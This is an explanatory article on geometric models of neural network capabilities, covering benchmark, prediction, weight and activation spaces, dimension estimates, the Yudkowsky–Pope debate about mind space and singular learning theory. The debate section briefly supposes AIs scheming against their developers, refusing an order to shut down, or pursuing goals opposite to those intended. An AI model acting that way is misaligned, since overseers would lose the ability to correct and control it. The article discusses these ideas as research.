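# Geometric models of capabilities as manifolds in neural networks

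## Capabilities as positions in a space: the basic ideas

Geometric models of capabilities use points, distances, curves and surfaces to describe what neural networks can do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. A geometric model represents each network, or each internal state of a network, as a point in a space. Similar networks lie close together, and the networks or states that share an ability form a set with a shape. Researchers use these models to study why abilities improve together, whether differently built networks end up alike, and how a change inside a network alters its output. They use the same terms for several quite different spaces, and a finding about one space rarely carries over directly to the others.

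### One model in four spaces

Llama 3.1 8B is a language model from Meta with about eight billion weights. A language model receives text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). At least four kinds of lists of numbers describe this model, each belonging to a different space.

The most familiar list consists of a model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Six benchmarks give six numbers, so the model is a point in a six-dimensional *score space*. The index behind *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines thirty-nine benchmarks, so its score space has thirty-nine dimensions. A surface in score space often represents a limit. For example, the frontier consists of the score combinations that no existing model beats on every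 benchmark at once. A submanifold, which is a curve or surface inside the larger space, represents a regularity among the scores. If a model's coding score determined all its other scores, every model would lie on a single curve.

Scores leave out most of the detail in the model's answers. Suppose someone instead asks forty-nine questions of the form "What day is four days after Monday?", one for each pairing of seven starting days with seven intervals, and records how much probability the model gives to each weekday and to everything else. Each question yields eight probabilities that add up to one, so seven of them determine the eighth, and the whole record has 49 × 7 = 343 free numbers. These are the model's coordinates in *prediction space*. In general, N inputs with C possible answers each make a space of N(C − 1) dimensions, as Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Training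 Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, that comes to 450,000 dimensions. Any network that answers the same questions has a place in the same space, whatever its internal design, and *A picture of the space of typical learnable tasks* (2022) uses this to compare networks that learned by very different methods. One network's answers over the course of its training can trace a curve in prediction space, and a whole family of networks can lie on a surface.

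*Weight space* has one coordinate for each weight, so about eight billion here. A curve in it may record a training run, and a submanifold may collect weight settings that all compute the same function from inputs to outputs. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, explain the best-known reason why so many settings are equivalent. Swapping two neurons (the network's elementary units) within a layer, and swapping their outgoing connections to match, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of only ten neurons allows 3,628,800 orderings. Certain rescalings of the weights also leave the function unchanged, and because a scale can vary continuously, they trace out curves of equivalent networks. Two points far apart in weight space can therefore be the same model for all practical purposes.

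The remaining description requires looking inside the model while it runs. As Llama 3.1 8B processes a text, each layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers for each token, called the activations. Each list is a point in *activation space*. A point here represents one input at one stage of processing in one model, whereas a point in score, prediction or weight space represents an entire model. A curve in activation space represents a quantity that the model encodes. For example, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that the activations for the years 1900 to 1999 lie along a winding curve in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI.

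Researchers can measure the coordinates of all four spaces, but not those of "mind space", the imagined space of all possible minds that appears in arguments about AI. "Low-dimensional" means something different in each of the four. In score space, it means that a few numbers predict how a model does on many tests. In activation space, it means that a few numbers locate an input within one model's encoding of something like the date.

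### Dimension and distance on a coil of wire

One number is enough to locate a point on a coil of thin wire in a room: its distance along the wire from the lower end. The wire's *intrinsic dimension* is therefore one, although the room has three dimensions. A short enough stretch of the wire looks straight, so the wire is a *manifold*, a set that looks like ordinary flat space when viewed closely. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold for the same reason. A figure of eight on paper is not a manifold, because its crossing never looks like a single line, however closely it is viewed. The crossing is a *singularity*, and so is a sharp corner, because the set is not smooth there.

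Two points on neighbouring turns of the coil, one directly above the other, are ten centimetres apart in a straight line but about 6.28 metres apart along the wire. The shortest path that stays within a set is called a *geodesic*, although strictly only each short stretch of a geodesic has to be the shortest possible. Researchers who report that two models, or two internal states, are "close" have to say which distance they mean, because on a coiled set the two distances can differ by a factor of sixty.

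Real data are scattered points rather than a continuous curve, so geodesic distance has to be estimated. Modell and colleagues linked each year's activation to its ten nearest neighbours and measured distances along the links from the average position of 1900. The order they recovered matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99.

### Principal components and the participation ratio

Intrinsic dimension is hard to estimate from noisy points, so researchers often use a much easier substitute that starts from principal component analysis (PCA). For example, the data might be a table of many models' scores on six benchmarks, with each column rescaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. PCA finds the direction in the six-dimensional score space along which the models spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on until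 there are six. Each direction corresponds to a weighted sum of the benchmark scores, and its *eigenvalue* is the variance of the models along it. Because each benchmark contributes a variance of one, the six eigenvalues add up to six.

Suppose they come out as 4, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. By a strict count the models occupy six dimensions, since no eigenvalue is zero, yet two thirds of the variance lies along one direction. The *participation ratio* expresses this as a single number, the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

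$$PR = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{6^2}{16 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01} = \frac{36}{17.36} \approx 2.1$$

Six equal eigenvalues would give a ratio of 6, and a single nonzero eigenvalue would give 1. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) describe the ratio as a softer count of eigenvalues, because adding a tiny eigenvalue barely changes it but raises the strict count by one. They also cite an earlier result that if you take as many leading directions as the ratio indicates, they typically cover 70 to 80 per cent of the variance. In the example, the top two cover 83 per cent.

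The value of 2.1 depends partly on the choice of formula. Another accepted formula, the effective rank, takes the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of their total, and it gives about 2.9 for the same six numbers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which uses both measures, attributes such gaps to the effective rank's greater sensitivity to small eigenvalues.

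Small samples also lower the measured participation ratio. For activations, Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule under which the reciprocal of the measured ratio equals 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ, where P is the number of inputs, Q the number of recorded neurons and γ the true value. If the true value is 50 and 100 neurons are recorded on 100 inputs, the plain calculation gives about 25, half the true value. Their paper provides a corrected estimator. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that in score space, n models can span at most n − 1 dimensions, however varied they are, and an ability that no benchmark tests adds no dimension.

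Curvature causes a different kind of error, because PCA measures variance only along straight directions. The coil of wire has variances of about 0.5, 0.5 and 0.08 along its three axes, which gives a participation ratio of about 2.3, although its intrinsic dimension is one. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, make the same point about brain recordings: PCA finds the flat space that contains a curved surface, and only nonlinear methods can recover the surface itself. The participation ratio can also be lower than the intrinsic dimension. The models in the six-benchmark example may well form a flattened cloud with an intrinsic dimension of six. A participation ratio near two is therefore compatible with a plane, a coiled curve or a blob that is longer in some directions than in others.

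### The manifold hypothesis, for data and for capabilities

The *manifold hypothesis* is primarily a claim about data: high-dimensional data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) uses the common example of faces. A photograph consists of thousands of pixel values, and almost all random settings of them produce noise, so the settings that show a face fill only a tiny part of the space. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) gives the example of images of one object under different lighting and camera positions, where only a handful of quantities change. It also cites a study of three-by-three-pixel image patches, which are points in nine dimensions but lie approximately on a two-dimensional surface.

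Stated that loosely, the hypothesis can hardly be false, because a curve with enough bends can pass through any finite set of points. Fefferman and colleagues therefore limit which manifolds count by capping the volume (for a curve, the length) and requiring a minimum *reach*, which is the distance within which every point of the surrounding space has a unique nearest point on the manifold. The coil has a reach of about five centimetres, because a point midway between two turns is equally near to both. With these limits, the hypothesis can be false for a given dataset, so statisticians can test it.

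*Discovering latent topology and geometry in data* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2022) partly explains why so much data should behave this way. In its general statistical model, each observation depends on a few hidden variables and includes noise. As the number of measured features grows, the principal component scores gather around a manifold with the same topology as the space of hidden variables.

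When the hypothesis is extended to capabilities, the points represent trained networks, or the internal states of one network, instead of data. The data version could be true even if the capability version were false. In score space, the proposal is that a few underlying numbers account for a model's results on many benchmarks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) adopts this as a working hypothesis and relates those numbers to the computing power used in training. In prediction space, the claim is that trained networks occupy a thin slice of all the possible patterns of answers. The weight-space version holds that the settings that solve a task form extended curves or sheets. The activation-space version holds that a model encodes a varying quantity along a curve or surface, called a *representation manifold*.

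### Where the ideas come from

Many of these ideas are older than large language models. In cognitive science, Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces treats meaning as geometry. *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* (Gärdenfors, 2024) summarizes the theory, in which an object is a point whose coordinates are qualities such as hue, saturation and brightness. The distance between two points represents how dissimilar the objects are. A natural property such as "red" occupies a convex region, so anything lying between two red things is also red. The theory predicts that no language has a single word for "green or orange".

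A curved manifold is not convex. The straight line between two points on the coil leaves the wire at once, so if a network stores a concept on a curve, the point halfway between two good examples may not represent anything. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from Goodfire, a company that studies network internals, describes such a case in a small model trained to predict images of a car in a valley. Moving the model's internal state in a straight line between two car positions took it through regions where the predicted image was garbled.

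Neuroscientists treat the joint activity of many neurons as one point, with one coordinate per neuron. In this approach, called neural population geometry, all pictures of dogs produce one cloud of points and all pictures of cats another, and recognising a dog means separating the clouds. Researchers have borrowed these methods to study artificial networks. Both fields use the word "manifold" loosely. Chung and Abbott concede that the "neural manifolds" of their field are often not manifolds in the mathematical sense, mainly because of noise but also because of sparse sampling, and *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* criticises the word's misuse in machine learning.

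The distances in prediction space come from information geometry, which treats probability distributions as points on a curved surface. Mao and colleagues take the square root of each probability, which turns a model's answer to a question into a point on a sphere of radius one. Geodesics are then arcs of great circles. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 while another gives them 1 and 0. The ordinary average gives the favoured answer a probability of 0.75, but the midpoint of the geodesic gives it about 0.85. The same change in probability covers more distance near certainty because the underlying Fisher information metric reflects how easily two distributions could be told apart from samples.

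### Four claims that need separate evidence

"These networks lie on a low-dimensional manifold" can mean that the set has few dimensions, that it is smooth, that different models share it, or that it causes behaviour. Writers often conflate these claims, but evidence for one may not establish the others.

A participation ratio, or any similar count, is evidence about the number of dimensions and little else. Three tight clusters of models in score space would give a ratio of two at most, but they would not form a surface, because the space between them would be empty. Showing that a set is smooth also requires evidence that intermediate points exist and that the set has no crossings or corners. Fitting a curve cannot provide this evidence alone. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) drew a curve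 through the average activations for the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. Their method always yields a smooth curve, so the informative result is how the model behaved when they placed its internal state between the averages.

Whether models share a manifold is much easier to test in prediction space than in activation space, because prediction space has the same axes for every network. In prediction space, Mao and colleagues compared 151,407 snapshots of networks with different designs and training methods. A three-dimensional map preserved 76 per cent of the structure in the distances between the snapshots (by a measure similar to explained variance). This is good evidence that the networks share a set with few dimensions. It is much weaker evidence that the set is smooth, although they call it a manifold. Two networks' activation spaces have no common axes and may differ in their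 number of dimensions, so any claim that the networks share a manifold there depends on a rule for translating one space into the other.

Showing that a manifold causes behaviour requires intervening on it. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer with points along a path from one weekday to another. When the path followed the fitted curve, the model's probability moved through the days in order, but when the path was straight, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. The team reports similar results for months, letters and ages, for graph structures that a language model picks up from its prompt, and for a video model of a car in a valley, though in all of these tasks the researchers knew the structure of the concepts in advance. Nobody can run an equivalent test on a principal component of benchmark scores, because it is a weighted sum calculated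 from the scores after the models have been tested. Epoch AI found that the leading component of its benchmark data captures about half the variance, and describes two explanations that would look much the same in the scores. One underlying ability may drive everything, or developers may work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want all of them.

### Capability and behaviour

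A model's *behaviour* is what it outputs on given inputs. Its *capability* is what it can do when suitably prompted, trained or equipped (with a search tool, say). The two differ whenever a model could do something but by default does not. For example, a model that refuses every question about toxic chemicals will do badly on a toxicology test, so it will have the same position in score space as a model that knows no toxicology.

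Philosophers and engineers have not agreed on what "capability" should mean. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability*, observe that evaluating capabilities became a key subfield of machine learning before anyone examined the notion itself. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability operationally, as present if average performance over a range of queries and prompts stays significantly above a baseline. It separates latent capabilities, which prompting or a change to the model's activations can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. If any amount of further training is allowed, almost every large network is capable of almost anything, so a claim about capability means little unless it specifies how much help the model gets.

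Positions in score space and prediction space describe how models behaved under the prompts the tester chose. Even Epoch AI's "general capability" component is a pattern in test results. A model's weights determine what it would do under every prompt, including untried ones, but no one can read this off from its position in weight space. Activations show what happens inside the model on particular inputs. To infer a capability from any of these measurements, someone must also change the prompt, the activations or the weights and observe what the model does.

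## The dispute over how much of mind space AI systems occupy

People argued about AI in terms of a space of possible minds, which nobody can measure, long before anyone compared networks by their answers or activations. The philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about this space in a 1984 paper, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) cites Sloman, treats every mind as a piece of software and argues that there are infinitely many. The current dispute is about where in this space AI systems will be. Human psychology is a poor guide to what they will do if they could be almost anywhere, but it may be a fairly good one if they have to end up near humans.

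### Yudkowsky's map

The best-known picture of mind space comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) describes a sphere in which all humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much. Around the dot is an ellipse of "transhuman" minds, which may be far smarter than humans but would still be recognisable as people. A wider region contains whatever those minds might grow into. The rest of the sphere holds all other minds, including AIs too odd to belong to any of these groups.

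Yudkowsky uses the map to warn against generalizing. He thinks "What will AIs do?" is a trick question, because "AI" covers almost the whole sphere, much as a word for everything that isn't a duck would cover almost the whole world. He considers only the minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. There are about two to the power of a trillion such specifications, a number with some 300 billion digits. Each one is a chance for a claim about all minds to be false, or for a claim that at least one mind does something to be true.

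This count is crude, because most strings of a trillion bits presumably don't specify a mind at all, and some claims about all minds hold however many minds there are. For example, if minds are programs, no mind can work out for every program whether it will eventually stop, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can. But Yudkowsky claims only that almost any logically consistent property you might name belongs to some possible mind, which is hard to dispute.

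He used the picture again on the podcast *Bankless* in 2023, describing a giant sphere with all humans in one tiny corner. He compared humans to cars of the same make and model that differ only slightly in colour.

### Pope's thin manifold

Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) calls this picture extremely misleading. Pope works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the values and goals that people intend, and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5 per cent. He starts from the manifold hypothesis and suggests imagining real data as a sparse hairball, whose thin, tangled strands fill a minuscule part of the surrounding space. He expects that the powerful intelligences that arise in universes like ours, and those that people could build in the near future, each fill a similarly minuscule part of mind space. The size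 of the whole space is therefore a bad guide to how similar two of these minds will be.

The argument so far doesn't establish where the strands are. Pope next argues that very few learning processes can produce a powerful mind under real conditions. The best AI systems of the time learned mostly by predicting their data, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and he thinks the human brain learns in much the same way. The researchers behind these systems were mostly looking for whatever worked on language, not trying to copy the brain, so Pope takes the resemblance as a sign that few other solutions exist.

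He argues that once the learning process and the data are fixed, there is little room for the resulting mind to vary. He cites work in which researchers joined parts of separately trained networks, and an image classifier trained by adjusting only 40 numbers instead of nearly 30 million. These results concern activation space and weight space in networks with similar designs and data, so they support this claim much better than one about all the minds that people might build.

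The data are also limited, since most of what developers could use to train a powerful AI in the near future was human text, much of it from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Pope concludes that near-future minds will occupy a region far more compact than mind space and closer to humans than you'd expect. He also thinks these minds will differ more because of their data than because of their architecture or training algorithm, since learning processes are much simpler than data. Human minds would then be spread quite widely over the region, because people have varied experiences and most AIs would learn from human records.

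### Forty dimensions, of which humans use three

Vaniver, a LessWrong user, replied to the objections Pope had posted on the forum. Vaniver accepted the description of manifolds but didn't think it contradicted Yudkowsky. Vaniver argued that Yudkowsky's comparison of humans to cars of one model in different colours already implies that human minds have a low intrinsic dimension, which would literally be three because colour has three dimensions. If mind space had 40 intrinsic dimensions and humans were fixed on 37 of them and varied on the other three, they would still be confined to a tiny part of the space, as Yudkowsky said. Vaniver agreed that a picture with 40 million dimensions would be comically wrong, but doubted that Yudkowsky had meant anything like that.

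Pope replied that this was why he had stressed how little information the architecture and training algorithm contribute compared with the data. If data matter most, a network trained on human data can come very close to human minds along the dimensions that concern values and behaviour, without copying every quirk of the brain. He conceded that there were still huge gaps between the text a language model learns from and whatever human brains learn to optimize, and was surprised that the method had worked as well as it had.

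Both sides can accept the figure of 40, because the dispute depends on how far AI systems range along the 37 dimensions on which humans don't vary. Suppose each coordinate runs from 0 to 1. Humans can have any value on three coordinates but always have 0.5 on the other 37, so the two most different humans are √3, or about 1.73, apart. If AIs are scattered evenly across all 40 coordinates, a typical AI is about 1.76 from the nearest possible human, slightly more than the greatest distance between any two humans. But if AIs stay within 0.05 of the human value on each of the 37 coordinates, every AI is within about 0.30 of the nearest possible human. The first case fits Yudkowsky's position and the second fits Pope's, even though AIs vary along 40 dimensions and humans along three in both cases.

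### Dimension, volume and distance

Dimension, volume and the distance between points are easy to confuse, because everyday objects that are large by one measure tend to be large by the others. A curve has one dimension and no volume, but its ends can be 100 units apart. A filled ball of radius 1 in a 1,000-dimensional space has 1,000 dimensions, but no two points in it are more than 2 units apart. Minds that lay along such a curve could therefore differ much more than minds that filled the ball, even though the curve has far fewer dimensions.

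Volume is even less useful when there are many dimensions. Doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by two for every dimension, so in 1,000 dimensions a ball of radius 1 fills about one part in 10^301 of a ball of radius 2. Yet the small ball is half as wide as the large one, so if the large ball represents all of mind space, two minds in the small ball can still have half the maximum possible difference between them. A population of AIs that occupies a negligible share of mind space could therefore be extremely diverse, or its members could be very similar to one another and very far from humans.

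This leaves part of Pope's case intact. Thin manifolds support his point that a vast mind space doesn't imply vast differences among the minds that actually exist. But his claim that near-future AIs will be close to humans in that space depends on his premises about learning processes and data, which thinness can't replace. The same calculation is also a reason not to read too much into Yudkowsky's tiny dot. If the dot is tiny only in volume, humans might still differ from one another by a good part of the sphere's width.

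### What distance between minds could mean

All of this arithmetic depends on there being a distance to calculate. *Mind design space*, a reference entry on LessWrong, calls mind space a configuration space, which turns descriptions into positions. In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, Yudkowsky explains the idea with colours. It's hard to judge by eye how much closer blue is to blue-green than to red, but easier with amounts of red, green and blue as coordinates. He gives blue as (0, 0, 5), blue-green as (0, 3, 2) and red as (5, 0, 0), which puts blue about 4.2 units from blue-green and 7.1 from red.

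Distance also depends on how the coordinates are weighted. If differences in green count three times as heavily, blue-green moves to about 9.5 units from blue, and red is now the nearer of the two. The human eye is much more sensitive to green light than to blue, so this wouldn't be an absurd choice. People can at least check a proposed scale for colours against what observers see, but there is no agreed list of coordinates for minds, let alone an agreed way to weight them.

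A list of shared parts doesn't show how similar two systems are, because very different systems can have similar parts and, presumably, similar systems can have different ones. Yudkowsky's essay points out that animals, plants and bacteria all rely on essentially the same molecular machine, ATP synthase, and suggests that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a human is to a petunia. In a comment on the essay, Phil Goetz agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but rejected this argument for it. Every English document contains the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu more alike than two novels from different countries.

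Measurable distances also have problems as measures of the distance between minds. In weight space, two copies of one network can be far apart merely because their neurons are in a different order. The length of the shortest program that converts one design into another would avoid that, but by that measure flipping one sign in a reward function is a tiny edit, even though it may leave a system pursuing the opposite of what its developers wanted. Distance in prediction space tracks conduct much better if the right questions are chosen. Two models that agree on 9,990 of 10,000 questions are close together, even if the ten they disagree on are about whether to obey an order to shut down.

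Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who has written with Pope, pressed this objection in a forum debate over whether to pause AI development. She asked people to stop calling mind space "enormously broad" unless they could give a measure on it that wasn't totally arbitrary. The objection is a good one, but it applies equally to her co-author Pope's claim that the manifold of near-future minds is "surprisingly small". She also asked whether concepts and values might converge in systems that learn from similar data, as distantly related species sometimes evolve similar bodies. That suggestion is easier to test than any claim about the size of mind space, because researchers can compare particular concepts across models.

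### Possible minds and likely minds

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear that the two claims are about different sets of minds. Yudkowsky's essay is about the minds that could exist, whereas Pope's manifold contains the minds that people are likely to build soon. The second set can be small even if the first is boundless. The commenter stcredzero separated the two more than a decade before Pope did, under MinibearRex's repost of the essay, *SEQ RERUN: The Design Space of Minds in General* (2012). The commenter ranked possible AIs, evolved intelligences and humans from the largest set to the smallest, then asked about the AIs that a near-term human civilization could practically invent.

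The conflict begins when someone uses the range of possible minds to predict which AIs developers will build. The inference from "most possible minds are unlike humans" to "the next AI will probably be unlike humans" assumes that developers draw from the space more or less at random. *Counting Arguments and AI*, an essay on a personal blog, compares this reasoning to the claim that a protein is as unlikely to assemble itself as a tornado is to assemble a Boeing 747. People who make the protein claim often quote odds such as one in 10^77, but these ignore selection, which discards the failures in every generation and so makes evolution non-random even though mutation is random. Belrose and Pope make a related objection to the view that AIs will probably scheme against their developers because so many possible goals would lead them to. They reject its assumption that possibilities should count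 as equally likely when nobody knows which is true.

In Yudkowsky's favour, training may still lead to an unpleasant mind even if it isn't a random search. It selects for performance on the training data, and two very different minds might perform equally well there. In the interview he guessed that a system trained very hard to predict humans might come to like tiny things that technically count as human but are much easier to predict. So training on human data wouldn't guarantee a human-like mind. Pope answers that these models predict text but don't have prediction as a goal, much as people constantly predict what they're about to see without longing to sit in a dark room where prediction is easy. He adds that developers' success in giving a model a tendency roughly depends on how much data demonstrates it, and there are far more examples of people acting on human values than of people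 pursuing some bizarre goal.

This argument is strong as long as human examples supply most of the training. Pope discusses an exception, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without any human games. He explains that this was possible because a computer can play unlimited games of Go and score them exactly, and that nothing similar exists for open-ended work such as scientific research. His conclusion therefore depends on how much of their ability future systems gain from tasks that a computer can score.

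In 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, returned to the picture of a large space of possible intelligences, describing animal intelligence as a single point or a little cloud within it. He attributed its position to the pressures that formed it. Animals had to survive in a dangerous physical world. Language models start by imitating human text, then developers reward them for solving problems, and companies keep the versions that users like. Karpathy's argument is about systems that already exist, so distinguishing possible minds from likely ones doesn't rebut it. He and Pope agree that training determines where a mind falls in this space, but Pope emphasises the human text, while Karpathy emphasises the differences between what evolution and developers reward.

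## Mathematical theory: when an ability corresponds to a manifold

Weight space, activation space and the space of functions that a network can compute all have definite coordinates, unlike mind space. In each, mathematicians can define an ability exactly and work out the shape of the corresponding set. In weight space, the set contains every weight setting that solves a given task. In function space, it contains every function that a given network design can compute, so a network of that design can perform a task only if the set includes the function the task requires. In activation space, each category of input has its own set of points, and the ability is telling the categories apart.

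### Weight settings that solve a task

Suppose a network with n weights has to fit d training examples exactly, and each example pairs an input with one correct output number. Each example gives one equation in the n weights. In three-dimensional space, the solutions to one equation usually form a surface, and adding a second equation usually reduces them to a curve. By the same reasoning, the weights that satisfy all d equations should form a set of dimension n − d, as long as there are more weights than examples.

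Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, turned this count into a theorem about the squared loss, which is the sum of the squared errors on all the examples and is zero only when the network fits every one. If the outputs vary smoothly with the weights, the weight settings with zero loss form a smooth submanifold of dimension n − d (possibly empty), though the data may first need an arbitrarily small change. The proof treats the d errors as the coordinates of a map from weight space to a d-dimensional space. A weight setting is well behaved if small adjustments to it can change the d errors independently. If every setting that fits the data is well behaved, the solutions form a smooth set of the expected dimension. If some aren't, Sard's theorem, a standard result in geometry, guarantees that a tiny shift in the correct outputs will make all the solutions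 well behaved.

The two-weight network f(x) = w₁·w₂·x, trained on one example with input 1 and the desired slope as the correct output, shows both cases. For a slope of 1, the solutions form the hyperbola w₁·w₂ = 1, a smooth one-dimensional set, which matches the predicted dimension of 2 − 1. For a slope of 0, at least one weight has to be zero, so the solutions are the two axes of the plane, which cross at the origin, a singularity. There, changing either weight alone leaves the product at zero, so the origin isn't well behaved in the sense of the proof. The theorem allows small changes such as raising the desired slope from 0 to 0.001, which turns the cross back into a hyperbola.

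Cooper also shows that at a solution where the equations are independent, the loss curves upwards in d directions and has no curvature in the other n − d. For a slope of 1, the matrix of second derivatives at w₁ = w₂ = 1 has eigenvalue 4 across the hyperbola and 0 along it. For a slope of 0, both eigenvalues are zero at the crossing, although the solution set has only one dimension. Counting directions without curvature at a singularity can therefore overstate the dimension of the set.

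Solution sets in realistic networks are very high-dimensional. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) restates the theorem for networks with several outputs, each of which adds an equation per example. Ten outputs and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 give 500,000 equations, so if a network with ten million weights has exact solutions, they would form a 9.5-million-dimensional set. For networks with one output and a suitable smooth activation function (the nonlinear step in each neuron), Cooper proves that solutions exist once the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. The 2020 paper suggests that far fewer neurons should be enough.

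The small change to the data matters because an ability usually depends on a regularity in the data. Take f(x) = w₁·w₂·w₃·x, with three weights, and two examples of a single rule: 1 goes to 1, and 2 goes to 2. The formula n − d gives a solution set of dimension 3 − 2 = 1. But any weights that fit the first example also fit the second, so the solutions form the surface w₁·w₂·w₃ = 1, which has dimension two. If the second output changes from 2 to 2.01, no weights fit both examples and the set is empty. The theorem remains true only because it allows this small change, which destroys the rule. When a network can capture the rule behind its data, redundant examples add no constraint, and n − d can be much too low.

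A network can also fit the examples without having the ability. Suppose the ability is to return any input unchanged, and the network computes f(x) = ax + bx². Every point on the line a + b = 1 fits the single example f(1) = 1, but only a = 1, b = 0 works for every input. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) refines Cooper's picture with this distinction. It notes that most exact solutions generalize badly, and studies the shape of the smaller set that generalizes well.

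Real networks depart from the theorem's assumptions in other ways. Many use the ReLU activation function, which isn't smooth because it has a corner at zero. For networks with smooth activations, *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) suggests using results like Cooper's to extend its own bounds. Large language models usually learn from far more tokens than they have weights, and no model can predict ordinary text with certainty, so they can't fit their training data exactly.

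People also don't require a model to be exact before they credit it with an ability. If any slope between 0.9 and 1.1 is good enough, the solutions fill a band around the hyperbola, which is two-dimensional like the plane itself. Most definitions of an ability that tolerate small errors will likewise give a region of full dimension in weight space, and the region's volume is then more informative than its dimension.

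### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how this volume shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings, within some bounded region, whose loss is below ε. As ε approaches zero,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where c is a constant, λ is the *learning coefficient* and m is a whole number, the *multiplicity*. A smaller λ means that more volume survives at strict tolerances.

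For the two-weight network, both quantities follow from a short calculation. Let each weight range from −2 to 2, and let the loss be the squared difference between w₁·w₂ and the desired slope. A loss below ε then means that w₁·w₂ is within √ε of that slope. For a slope of 1, take a positive w₁ between ½ and 2. The acceptable values of w₂ form an interval of length 2√ε/w₁. Integrating over w₁ gives 2√ε·ln 4, and the negative branch of the hyperbola doubles this:

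$$V_1(\varepsilon) \approx 4\ln 4\,\sqrt{\varepsilon} \approx 5.5\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

So λ = ½ and m = 1. For a slope of 0, consider the quarter of the square in which both weights are positive. There w₂ can take any value up to √ε/w₁, or up to the edge of the square when w₁ is below √ε/2. That gives an area of √ε + √ε·ln(4/√ε), and the four quarters together give

$$V_0(\varepsilon) = 4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\left(1 + \ln\frac{4}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\right) \approx 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + 9.5\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

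Here λ is again ½, but m = 2. The extra logarithm appears because the axes cross at the origin, and the band of acceptable weights around each axis gets wider towards that point. At ε = 0.0001, the areas are about 0.055 for a slope of 1 and 0.28 for a slope of 0, a ratio of about five. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the ratio is about eight.

Some singularities also lower λ, which matters much more. If the two weights must be equal, the network computes f(x) = w²·x. For a slope of 1, the acceptable weights form two intervals around 1 and −1 with a total length of about 2√ε, so λ is ½. For a slope of 0, the loss is w⁴, and the acceptable weights form a single interval around zero of length 2ε^¼, so λ is only ¼. The second length is ten times the first at ε = 0.0001 and a hundred times at ε = 10⁻⁸. If the solution set is smooth and the loss curves upwards in d directions around it, λ is d/2, so 2λ works as an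 effective number of parameters, roughly the number of weights that have to be set precisely.

The usual argument that learning favours large volumes is Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every weight setting. After d examples, it multiplies each probability by e^(−dL), where L is that setting's average loss (measured as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer), and rescales the results to add up to one. Settings whose loss is well over 1/d above the best in their region end up with very little probability. The total for a region of weight space thus depends on its lowest loss and on its volume at a tolerance of about 1/d. Taking logarithms and dropping smaller terms, each region has a cost of

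$$dL_{\min} + \lambda \ln d$$

and the learner favours the region with the lowest cost.

Suppose one region contains a perfect solution with λ = 10, and another contains a cruder solution with λ = 5 that loses an extra 0.01 per example. After n examples, each region's free energy is roughly its total extra loss plus λ ln n, and the region with the lower free energy is more probable. After 1,000 examples, the free energies are about 69 for the perfect solution and 45 for the crude one, so the crude solution is far more probable. After 10,000 examples, they are about 92 and 146, so the perfect solution is now more probable. The theory can thus explain a sudden change in what a learner does as its data accumulate. Some AI safety researchers hope to use the geometry around a trained network's weights to identify the algorithm it has learned.

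Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, though. Gradient descent follows one noisy path from one starting point, and it's plausible, but not guaranteed, that its chance of ending up in a region is proportional to the region's volume. Slopes of 0 and 1 are also never alternative solutions for the same data, because the example determines which slope is right. Volume can affect which solution is chosen only when the solutions fit about equally well, or while there are too few examples to separate them.

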